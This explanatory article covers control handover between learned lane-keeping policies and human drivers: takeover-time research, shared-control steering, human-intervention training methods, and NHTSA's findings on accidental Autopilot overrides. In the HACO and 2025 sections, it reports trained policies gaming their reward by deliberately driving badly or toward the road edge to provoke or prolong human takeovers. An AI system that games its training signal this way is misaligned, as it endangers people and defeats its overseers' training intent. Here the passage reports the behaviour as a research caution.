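
Designers can freeze the integrator during the override or reset it to zero. Freezing keeps a useful correction for the side wind, but that correction may be wrong if the wind has dropped. Resetting removes old errors, but the car may drift until the integrator rebuilds the right correction. openpilot freezes its steering integrator, which suits overrides that last a few seconds. Its speed controller uses both methods, as *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longcontrol* shows. It resets the integrator when speed control is off, and freezes it in one situation so that the car doesn't accelerate to compensate for extra braking.

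Before handback begins, the car should check that the policy can steer safely. GM makes the driver centre the car first, which helps prevent handback in the middle of a swerve. But a car coming back after steering around the tyre tread can cross the middle of the lane while still moving sideways at 1 metre per second, so its angle to the lane should be small too.

The driver's attention also matters, particularly in a hands-free system. GM's *Super Cruise 101* lists the conditions for first engaging Super Cruise, including visible lane markings, no system faults and a sufficiently attentive driver. Repeating these checks at every resumption makes sense because the road and the driver's attention may have changed during the override.

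Each added check can also keep the policy from resuming when the driver expects it to. If the policy waits for the car to be centred in its lane and the driver lets go slightly too far to the left, the car may drift over the line. The driver expects automatic resumption but gets something closer to latched disengagement. If a check fails while nobody is steering, the car therefore has to issue a takeover request immediately, and changing the colour of a light is unlikely to be enough.

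## How does the policy give control to a driver who was not steering?

In the tyre tread case, the driver had seen the danger and gripped the wheel before the car had to act. When the system starts the transfer, the policy is steering and the driver may be looking at a phone as the car approaches a limit of the system, such as missing lane markings. The car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on the display, and then has to pass the steering to someone who may not know what is on the road.

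Drivers can be inattentive even at Level 2, where they are supposed to watch the road. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a research review for the UK's transport department, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) concluded that drivers pay less attention when the car handles both steering and speed, and less still when they may take their hands off the wheel.

### From the request to stable control

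After a takeover request, a distracted driver goes through several steps, some of which overlap:

1. The driver's eyes leave the phone or tablet.
2. The eyes reach the road.
3. The hands touch the wheel.
4. The driver makes a first deliberate steering or braking input.
5. The driver's steering becomes steady and suits the road.

A driver can take longer to move their hands than to notice and understand the takeover request, according to earlier work cited in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). A louder alarm therefore can't shorten the delay much for a driver who has to put down a tablet.

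The fourth step doesn't mean the driver has recovered control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as taking over by the usual measure, but did nothing else to avoid a collision.

That measure comes from *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), which counted an input as deliberate once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved 10% of its travel. With the wheelbase and steering ratio in Dataspeed's code, a 2-degree turn of the wheel produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.7 m/s² at 30 metres per second, ignoring tyre slip. A driver could turn the wheel that far just by grabbing it clumsily.

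Other researchers use different end points for takeover time. The standard ISO 21959 defines it as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) notes that some researchers take this "start" to mean physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel, and others the first conscious input. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) stops timing when the driver presses two buttons at once. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) stops when the steering is steady.

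The following invented example shows how much the choice matters for a single driver:

| Event that ends the "takeover time" | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| Hands touch the wheel | 1.6 |
| Wheel moves at all | 1.8 |
| Driver presses both buttons | 2.0 |
| Wheel has turned 2 degrees | 2.4 |
| Steering becomes steady | 7.0 |

All five numbers describe the same takeover, so a takeover time means little without its definition. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) uses yet another definition, the time between the driver taking over and the collision.

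### Warnings of five and seven seconds

Gold and colleagues studied how early a takeover request must come. In a moving-base simulator, 32 BMW employees with an average age of 28 worked on a visual task while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. They were told that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring.

After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved away and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The request sounded at that moment, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would hit the wreck. The automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked. A separate group drove the same route manually, without a warning. The researchers excluded four drivers in the automated group for noticing the crash early.

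| Average result | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| Drivers analysed (automated, manual) | 15, 5 | 13, 8 |

Drivers given a 7-second warning braked about one second later than those given 5 seconds, but still had more room to stop. A driver who brakes 2.06 seconds into a 5-second warning has 98 metres left and must slow at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time, whereas one who brakes 3.10 seconds into a 7-second warning has 130 metres left and needs only 4.3 m/s².

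In the 5-second group, three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty, so nobody hit anything there, but some drivers might have on a real motorway.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that automated driving worsened drivers' responses than that a 7-second warning is safer than a 5-second one. Accelerations differed significantly between automated and manual driving but not between the two warning times, and the groups were small. Even so, Liang and colleagues report that 7 seconds became a common choice in later experiments.

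### Drivers who can take their time

A car can prompt the driver to take over well before it leaves the part of the motorway where its system works. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied such transfers in a simulator at 70 mph. The 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and resumed control at their own pace when prompted.

Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the speed they were travelling, the slowest driver would have covered about 800 metres before taking over. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues later summarised this work in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* and put the median delay from having no time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending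 on the task.

The driver who took 25.7 seconds chose that pace and might have been much quicker in an emergency. Even so, that time is a reason not to design for the average driver. If the system stopped steering after the time an average driver needs, many slower drivers would be left in a car that nobody is steering.

### What 129 studies have in common

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants and reported 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study to see what caused the differences.

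| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The other results are better supported and suggest that what the driver is holding matters more than whether the driver is looking at something else.

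Zhang and colleagues explain the first row by separating a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers who get a longer warning use the extra time to check mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slower takeover doesn't necessarily mean they perform worse, and a short takeover time can be a sign of danger.

The 2.72-second figure is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. Most experiments tested each person more than once, and people with practice respond about a second faster than an owner facing a first request. The averages also usually leave out drivers who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

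An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Drivers in Gold's 7-second group took a mean of 3.65 seconds to start steering, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. If these times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 20 would take more than 6.1 seconds to start steering, and about one in 50 would reach the wreck without having steered. A group of 13 is far too small to confirm such a tail, but crashes come from these slow responses. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish a safe warning time.

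### Recent evidence, and warnings that adapt

Tests of real cars suggest that some give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety* tested two vehicles in situations beyond their steering systems' abilities. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the 0.7 seconds that disengaged drivers took just to begin steering in the research cited by Becker and colleagues, so a driver of either car has to notice the problem without help.

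Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. They also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's figure. The difference may come from who was driving and how closely they were watching, so it doesn't show that ordinary drivers take over faster on real roads.

No fixed warning suits every case. One study in the review found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. If a request comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose

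time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

where the time budget is the time from the request until the system reaches its limit, and the buffer is for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre. From the budgets that earlier studies recommended, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6.00. At 30 metres per second, the total comes to 260 metres, so the car has to recognize its own limit at that distance. A map can supply this for the end of a motorway, but not for a strip of tyre tread.

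Predicting how long a driver will need to take over is also difficult. Pakdamanian and colleagues trained neural networks on the ten seconds before each takeover request, using eye movements, heart rate, sweating, the driver's other task and data from the car. The networks sorted takeover times into under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer, with 93% accuracy. They predicted the quality of the driving that followed with 83% accuracy. The data came from 17 people aged 18 to 30 in a desktop simulator, and "takeover time" meant the time until they pressed the buttons to take over. A car that relied on such a prediction would still need to leave enough time for a slow driver whom the network had classed as fast.

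### When the steering has changed

A driver who is alert and has both hands on the wheel may still steer badly at first. People learn how far to turn the wheel by driving, and that knowledge can go out of date while the policy steers.

*Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of this in a real car. Drivers made a lane change, and then the car drove itself back to the start. When they took the wheel again, the steering ratio had changed. Co-author Lene Harbott told Popular Science that drivers given more sensitive steering overshot the first turn and made many more corrections. Knowing about the change in advance didn't prevent this.

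The drivers adapted with practice. As a result, they turned the wheel too little when the researchers restored the original steering, according to R&D World. Stanford Bio-X cautions that the car was a research vehicle and that the study covered only one kind of handover.

In a car with an ordinary steering shaft, the steering ratio usually stays the same. But a motor that fades out after a takeover changes how much force the driver needs to steer by the same amount, which may cause similar errors. A gradual transfer can therefore avoid a sudden jolt but still make the wheel respond differently as the transfer proceeds.

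### Raising the driver's share as performance improves

The simplest gradual transfer follows a clock. Lv and colleagues instead made it depend on whether the driver was ready. Their system checks two things:

- A camera-based monitor judges whether the driver is paying attention.
- The software estimates the stiffness of the driver's arms from the wheel's movement and counts the muscles as ready above 2.5 newton metres per radian.

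The driver's maximum share of control is 30% if neither check succeeds, 60% if one does and 90% if both do. The system then compares driver torque with the torque it calculates for following its own path:

*α* = min(*α*max, *T*driver / *T*path)

Here *α* is the driver's measured share and *α*max is the cap. Once *α* reaches 90%, the cap rises to 100%. If the driver holds *α* between 90% and 100% for 1.5 seconds, the automation switches off.

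Meanwhile, a motor under the steering wheel applies a torque that the driver can feel. While *α* is below 60%, this torque guides the driver's hands in the right direction. Above 60%, it only supplies the difference between the driver's torque and the permitted share. For example, if the path needs 2 newton metres, the permitted share is 90% and the driver supplies 1.5 newton metres, the motor adds 0.9 × 2 − 1.5 = 0.3 newton metres. A second motor, further down the steering column, supplies the remaining 0.2 newton metres.

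Lv and colleagues tested this with 26 people in a modified SUV on a closed site. They read news on a phone until the takeover request, then took over in a bend or during a lane change. Each participant did both manoeuvres with the new system and with a plain fade, in which the automation's torque fell by 2.5 newton metres per second.

In the bend, drivers took an average of 8.0 seconds to reach steady steering with the fade and 4.4 seconds with the new system. This is a 45% reduction, but the paper reports 51.25%, which doesn't match its averages. In the lane change, the average fell from 7.9 seconds to 4.4. Drivers' torque also fluctuated less.

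The comparison favours the new system, however, because the test counted steering as steady when the driver's torque matched the automation's, and the guidance torque pushed drivers towards that match. A driver who took a slightly different but safe line would have scored badly. The car also took the bend, which had a radius of about 190 metres, at only 10 metres per second, so it needed a gentle 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the formula stops working on a straight road, where *T*path is close to zero.

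### Treating the transfer as a game

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, let the driver's share fall again if the driver strays from the path. They model the driver and the automation as two players who both apply torque to the steering wheel. In simplified form, each player tries to minimize

*J* = ½ ∫ (*q e*² + *r u*²) d*t*

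where *e* is the distance from the desired path, *u* the player's torque, and *q* and *r* set how much the player minds error and effort. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone.

The transfer works by changing *q*. The driver's weight is multiplied by *α* and the automation's by 1 − *α*. As *α* rises, the automation tolerates more error and does less to correct it. In the adaptive version,

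*α* = 1 − min(0.5 + *k*₁|*e*y| + *k*₂|*e*ψ|, 1)

where *e*y is the sideways error, *e*ψ the heading error, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. If *k*₁ is 0.5 per metre and the heading is correct, a driver exactly on the path has a share of 0.5. At 0.4 metres off the path the share is 0.3, and at 1 metre it is zero.

The formula never gives the driver more than half of the control. The driver gets full control only when the transfer period ends, whether or not they are coping, so a struggling driver could go from almost no control to all of it in one step. The paper's pseudocode also assigns the formula's result to the automation, which would reverse the intended effect and give a straying driver more control.

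To test the idea, the researchers recorded ten people driving manually in a simulator, fitted a driver model to each, and used the models to simulate takeovers at 120 km/h. In a double lane change, equal sharing reduced an error score by 10.64% compared with an instant switch, and the paper reports a further reduction of 14.44% for the adaptive version. In a single lane change, one modelled driver's steering input ranged over ±0.9 instead of about ±2.

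No person experienced any of these transfers. The models came from people who were already driving, so they leave out the distraction that makes takeovers difficult. The simulation could also set the driver's *q*, whereas a real car can change only its own *q*. Shehmar and colleagues plan to test the method with people in control.

### Is it dangerous to cap the driver's authority?

A cap delays a driver who needs to swerve. Suppose a car must move 1.5 metres sideways to miss the tyre tread. With full steering, it accelerates sideways at 2.5 m/s² and takes 1.1 seconds. If a 30% cap cuts the acceleration to 0.75 m/s² and the policy contributes nothing, the swerve takes 2.0 seconds and 27 more metres of road.

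The system of Lv and colleagues could prevent the swerve, rather than just delay it, because the lower motor always makes up the difference between the other torques and *T*path. Ignoring the guidance torque, if the path needs 1 newton metre to the right and the driver pulls left with 4, the motor applies 5 to the right. The total is still 1 to the right, so the car continues towards the tread unless the motor reaches its limit. The driver also can't gain more authority by pulling against the planned path, because that counts as a failure to match it. The published equations contain no exception for a hard pull, and the experiment excluded emergencies.

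Gold's drivers braked and swerved harder than they needed to, and Russell's overshot. A motor that softened those first movements might have helped them, but only if the automation still has a safe path, and the car may have issued the takeover request because it doesn't. Lv and colleagues assume that it does. Shehmar and colleagues go further and give the simulated driver and the automation the same path, so the driver never needs to disagree with the car.

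The objection is therefore strongest when the driver acts first or the request comes without notice. It is much weaker at a planned motorway exit, where the policy can still steer and a few seconds of shared control do little harm. A designer could limit capped transfers to planned exits and remove the cap at once if the driver brakes or pulls hard, much as the system in Radabaugh's patent switches off the automation when the driver steers with enough power. Some drivers would pull hard in panic, and the car would follow that steering too.

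A cap also can't help a driver who has too little time to understand the road. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites researchers who found that drivers in some situations could hardly ever regain stable control. They recommended that in those situations the car stop itself without asking the driver to take over.

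## What does an override mean for the learned policy itself?

A learned policy is harder to predict than a conventional lane-keeping controller, which calculates its steering from a formula, so an engineer can work out in advance what it will do from any position in the lane. The learned policy usually steers well in situations that resemble its training data, but an override can leave the car in one that doesn't, because the driver chose the path. The override also produces a record of what the driver did instead of what the policy would have done, which developers can use to train the next version.

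### What changes between override and handback

During the swerve round the tyre tread, the policy's video input shows the car moving left while the policy commands a turn to the right. openpilot's two-second video history samples ten moments. If the policy resumes 0.6 seconds after the driver lets go, about seven of those moments still come from the driver's manoeuvre. With a two-second release timeout, none do.

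This history could mislead the policy. In ordinary driving, a car that has moved steadily left for a second is often changing lanes, so a policy that has learned this pattern might continue to the left. If the policy also takes its own past commands as input, that input will include commands for a turn to the right that the car never made. Developers could avoid this mismatch by feeding in the car's actual steering instead.

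The car's position may also be unusual, because recordings of good driving contain few moments when the car is a metre off centre and pointing away from its lane. GM's rule that the driver must centre the car before Super Cruise resumes would therefore help a learned policy.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, measured the effect of an unusual starting position, although not after a real handback. They trained a group of neural networks to weave a simulated car between stationary ones, and measured "doubt" by how much the networks disagreed. Doubt tends to be high where training data is scarce. The policy crashed about once every 130 metres when it started from high-doubt positions, compared with about once every 1,650 metres from low-doubt ones, and it left the road 20 times as often.

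Some of the high-doubt positions may have been harder. The car could start up to 6 metres to either side of the median on a road with two 3-metre lanes, so it may sometimes have started off the road. It was also moving at only 4 to 5 metres per second.

The idea that the driver's motion affects the policy's memory is an inference from how such networks work. An experimenter could test it by handing control back to the policy at the same position and speed after two different histories.

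### Why copying good driving is not enough

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what a person did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, developers adjust the network until its output matches the driver's action at each recorded moment. On the road, small mistakes carry the car to places the driver never visited, where the policy makes larger mistakes, a problem researchers call compounding error. At 30 metres per second, a heading error of 0.1 degrees moves the car about half a metre sideways in ten seconds. A driver who always stayed in the middle of the lane never demonstrated how to steer back to it.

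In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) recorded an hour of a person driving in the MetaDrive simulator. The person reached the destination in 98% of runs, but a policy trained to copy those recordings reached it in only 1% of runs on new roads.

An older method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the policy drive and records what an expert would do in the situations it gets into. Developers add the expert's actions to the training data and retrain the policy. At each moment, a weighted random choice determines whether the car obeys the expert or the policy. Kelly and colleagues argue that this suits software experts better than people. A person whose steering works only some of the time perceives a lag and may start to overcorrect, which spoils the recorded actions.

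### HG-DAgger, where the driver decides

Kelly and colleagues' method, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, replaces the coin toss with the person's judgement:

1. Developers train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. The policy drives while an expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the car is entering an unsafe situation, they take over completely.
4. The expert steers back to safety. At each time step, the software records the policy's sensor input together with the expert's action.
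5. The expert hands control back, and the recording stops.
6. After several drives, developers add the recordings to the training data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

The expert decides when to take over and when to hand back control. The software keeps only the samples from the expert's recoveries, so the policy learns nothing directly from its own driving. In the test car, the expert took over by turning the steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. This is latched disengagement, and the button press marks exactly when each correction ends.

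The software also logs the policy's doubt at every takeover. It averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold, and treats situations where doubt exceeds it as unsafe for the policy. This threshold separated the low-doubt and high-doubt starting positions in the crash comparison. A car could use a similar check before handback, although Kelly and colleagues only proposed using doubt to switch to a more cautious controller.

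Kelly and colleagues tested three methods in a real car that drove among simulated obstacles, and compared the first 5,000 samples from each. The behavioural cloning policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They caution that so little driving limits the statistical significance of the result, and that the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognize and react to danger. An inattentive customer in a Level 2 car may be unable to do so.

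### LazyDAgger, with one threshold to start and another to end

In other designs, the software triggers the takeover. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict whether the policy's action differs from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. The supervisor takes control when the network predicts a difference above the threshold, and the policy resumes as soon as the network predicts a smaller one. Because both switches use the same threshold, control can pass back and forth frequently.

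*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added a lower threshold for ending an intervention, a form of hysteresis. If the thresholds were 10 and 3 degrees of steering-wheel angle, the supervisor would take over when the predicted disagreement reached 10 degrees, and the policy would resume only when the disagreement fell below 3. During an intervention, the software can measure the disagreement instead of predicting it, by comparing the policy's output with the supervisor's actions.

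Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the supervisor as

*B* = *L* × *C* + *D*

where *C* is the number of switches, *L* the time each switch costs and *D* the time spent in control. If each switch costs 5 time units, ten interventions of 2 units cost 5 × 20 + 20 = 120. Two interventions of 10 units cost only 5 × 4 + 20 = 40, for the same amount of demonstration.

In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger averaged 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and performed about as well as DAgger. It also cut switches by 60% when a real robot handled fabric. But the simulated tasks used an algorithm as the supervisor, and the method assumes that the robot can pause while control switches, which a car on a motorway can't do. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions to produce more varied training data, and few drivers would accept that in their steering.

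The rule for ending an intervention is easier to adapt to a car. The policy could resume only when its own steering command agrees with the driver's. The agreement would have to last, because the two might match briefly in the middle of a swerve.

### HACO, which treats a takeover as a cost

HG-DAgger discards the policy's own driving. Li and colleagues' method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization or HACO, learns from that driving as well. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying actions and learning which lead to better results. Normally a programmer writes a reward function to score the results, but HACO learns only from what the person does. Its objective is

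maximize E[*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *H*(π) − *Q*int(*s*, *a*)]

Here E is an average over the driving, *s* the situation, *a* the action and π the policy. *Q* is a score trained to be higher for the person's action than for the action they overrode. *H* measures the variety of the policy's actions, so this term encourages the policy to try actions the person permits. *Q*int is the expected cost of future takeovers.

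HACO charges that cost only at the first moment of each takeover:

*C* = 1 − (*a*policy · *a*human) / (|*a*policy| |*a*human|)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the driver's pair and the policy's pair point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Li and colleagues chose this formula because people often take over slightly late, when the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would discourage the correction. When they tried a fixed penalty, the trained policy never left the starting point.

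However, the formula doesn't account for the size of the actions. If the policy steers slightly left and the person steers hard left, and neither accelerates, the cost is zero.

HACO trained for about 50 minutes, with a person driving for roughly 27% of the 30,000 time steps. The policy then reached its destination in 83% of runs on new roads, compared with 4% for HG-DAgger after 50,000 steps. A conventional reinforcement learning method reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,760 safety violations during training, while HACO had 30.

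Without the takeover cost, the policy drove straight for the edge of the road. *Q* gave high scores to situations where the person would take over, so the policy learned to provoke takeovers. Each experiment used only one person, and Li and colleagues ran this variant once. The full version had a milder fault. People tend to rescue a car by slowing it down, so the policy learned to drive slowly and yield too often.

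### Work from 2025 and 2026

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) use a simpler score in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. Training pushes the score towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the policy's overridden action, then spreads these values to the moments that led up to those actions. They also tried giving a reward of +1 for every moment the person was in control. That failed because the policy could collect the reward by driving badly enough to keep the person in control.

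A correction may also be useful a moment after the person makes it. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, project the policy's path one second ahead and show it to the person, who takes over for the next second if the path leads to a crash. The software then assumes that the person would prefer the same correction in the first few predicted situations, even though the car never reaches them. For each of these situations, it minimizes

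−log σ(β log π(*a*human | *s*) − β log π(*a*policy | *s*))

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a*, β is a constant and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result falls as the person's action becomes more likely than the policy's. A second term trains the policy to imitate what the person actually did.

Predicting too few situations leaves out much of the danger, while predicting too many applies the correction where it no longer fits. For example, a slight turn that avoids an obstacle now may be too weak half a second later. The best setting in MetaDrive was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

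With real people supervising, the three methods compared as follows after 10,000 steps:

| Method | Share of steps driven by the person | Success on test roads |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 49% | 46% |
| HACO | 63% | 11% |

In the table, HACO trained for only a third of the steps it used to reach 83% in its own experiment, so the results show how quickly the methods learn rather than how well they eventually drive. Predictive preference learning took 12 minutes, but Cai and colleagues tested it only in simulation and assumed that the person always makes the right correction.

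*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied similar ideas to a policy that drives from camera images. The expert was a rule-based program with perfect information about the simulated road. It ran alongside the policy and took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the policy's by more than 0.2 on the simulator's scale. Training first taught the policy to imitate the expert's actions, then made those actions more likely than the policy's own first choice.

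One round of imitation alone raised the share of routes completed on time and without violations from 25% to 30%. Adding the preference step raised it to 35%, and four rounds of both raised it to 41%, after which further rounds helped little. Over the same training, the policy's average distance from recorded paths rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so closeness to the recordings would have been a poor measure of driving quality. The improvement is substantial, but it comes from an expert that never gets distracted or accidentally bumps the steering wheel.

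Robotics researchers have started to allow for imperfect corrections. An earlier method, HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains on demonstrations and corrections. *SiLRI*, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), learns how strongly a constraint should apply in each situation. On real robot arms, it reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with SiLRI, HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five physical tasks. Each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations, then the arm practises while a person corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that senses pushes and twists.

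A robot arm can usually stop while a person thinks, so success on these tasks doesn't show that the same methods would work with takeovers at motorway speed.

### How detection settings alter the data

Many of these experiments mark the takeover with a button, a paddle or a fixed time interval. A customer's car has to infer it from driver torque, and detection errors become errors in the training data. None of the driving experiments above measured how much damage these errors do, but simple calculations show how large they can be.

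If the takeover threshold detects the driver late, a method that records only takeovers misses the start of the correction. At motorway speed, a delay of 0.2 seconds after the driver begins to pull the wheel loses the first 6 metres of the swerve. The recording starts with the wheel already turned, so it omits how the driver left the policy's path.

The delay also affects methods that learn from the time before a takeover. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of an intervention as a sign that the person accepts the policy's actions, and Spencer and colleagues have their expert intervene when the policy is not "good enough". If a driver takes 0.7 seconds to react and the car takes another 0.2 seconds to detect the pull, a log with ten samples a second contains nine bad samples that count as acceptable. If the driver is looking at a phone, there may be hundreds.

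A high override threshold leaves out gentle corrections, so the data contains mostly hard pulls. This could teach the policy to correct its path abruptly. If developers combine data from car models with different thresholds, the same nudge may count as a correction in one model and as approval in another.

With a low threshold, accidental contact and potholes can trigger a takeover. The invented example for choosing a threshold had 1,000 jolts and 10 emergency pulls in 1,000 hours. The following table shows how many of the resulting takeovers would be false.

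| Takeover threshold (N m) | False takeovers | Emergency pulls detected | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 9.9 | 65% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5% |

Routine overrides, which the example leaves out, would reduce these shares. But a false label can teach the policy to copy the jolt if it learns by imitation, or discourage the correct steering that came before it if the training method penalizes takeovers.

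A long release timeout adds idle time to the end of a correction. For a robot arm trained with a method like HIL-SERL, the timeout is how long the software still treats the person as in control after they let go of the knob. Suppose the timeout is 0.4 seconds and the software records ten samples a second. A one-second correction then produces ten real samples and four idle ones, so 29% of the labels are wrong. For a 0.2-second nudge, the share is 67%. The idle samples record no movement, so the arm may learn to pause after every correction.

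In a car, the idle samples could be more dangerous because the car keeps moving. If a driver steers for three seconds in a bend and then lets go, with a two-second timeout, the last 40% of the recording shows the car drifting towards the outside of the bend but is labelled as human driving.

Developers can repair many of these errors after the drive. The car must detect a takeover within a fraction of a second, but the training software can examine the torque before and after it. The software can move the start of the correction back to the first sign of a pull, discard brief jolts and remove the timeout from the end. This requires a log of the torque itself, as does replaying drives to test a threshold.

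Some samples remain hard to label. While the motor's torque is fading, the recorded path may not be the one the driver wanted. A driver may also take over only to turn into a petrol station, and treating that override as a correction would penalize the policy for failing to predict the destination.

### What companies do with takeovers

Takeover data from customers' cars could help researchers measure these errors, but Liu and colleagues note that a lack of public data has held back academic work.

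A learned simulator, like the one comma.ai uses to train openpilot's policy, can start the car off centre or at an angle as often as developers like, which gives the policy practice in positions that are rare in normal driving. The simulator could also reproduce a driver's swerve before each handback, so that the policy learns to resume steering with that motion in its memory.

Tesla's safety claim for FSD v15 uses human interventions as a measure of progress, but an intervention count can also depend on detection settings. If a new version needed a harder pull on the steering wheel to register a takeover, the count could fall even if the policy drove no better.

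## What happens when a driver takes over without meaning to?

In a car with latched disengagement, an accidental takeover can leave nobody steering. If the cruise control stays on, the car also holds its speed. The US regulator NHTSA found 111 crashes of this kind when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system older than FSD.

Autopilot combines two functions. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead. A pull on the steering wheel could switch off Autosteer and leave the cruise control running.

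### The crashes NHTSA reviewed

The investigation, EA22-002, grew out of an earlier inquiry into Teslas that had struck emergency vehicles. It ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and covered about 2 million cars. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported through August 2023. The agency set aside 489 because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three types.

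| Crash type | Detailed analysis | Supplemental analysis | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | None |
| Driver accidentally overrode the steering | 55 | 56 | 111 | None |

The two analyses differ in the quality of their evidence. The detailed analysis covered 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, and investigators studied onboard video, data logs and crash recorders. The supplemental analysis covered 510 crashes from the following year. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) states that the supplemental analysis relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some crashes.

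Accidental overrides were involved in about 12% of the crashes in the detailed analysis and 11% in the supplemental one. The 55 such crashes in the detailed analysis injured one person and killed nobody. They were much less deadly than the frontal collisions, but a car that leaves its lane at speed can easily hit something more dangerous than a barrier.

NHTSA separately counted 75 crashes involving the test version of FSD, so the 111 crashes don't show how often this happens with FSD. They are still relevant to FSD because an override works in much the same way whichever software was steering.

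### Two ways to switch off the steering by accident

In the simpler case, the driver accidentally pushes the steering input past the takeover threshold, perhaps by leaning on the wheel while reaching for something or knocking it with a knee. Autosteer switches off and the car drifts out of its lane.

NHTSA also describes drivers who made enough intermittent steering inputs to change the car's heading, and usually ran off the road. The agency doesn't say whether or how Autosteer's software added up these inputs. But at motorway speed, even a small change of heading soon carries a car out of its lane.

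Autopilot's attention check may have contributed to unintended takeovers. Light torque on the steering wheel counted as a sign that the driver was holding on, but a stronger pull cancelled the automated steering. A driver who tugged the wheel to silence a reminder therefore had to pull hard enough to register but not hard enough to take over. NHTSA does not report how many crashes began this way.

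Of the 55 crashes in the detailed analysis, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after steering torque overrode Autopilot. Drivers may usually have longer than that to recover, because the sample contains only crashes. A driver whose car drifts slowly has more time to notice and correct the drift, so many slow drifts don't end in a crash and are left out of the sample.
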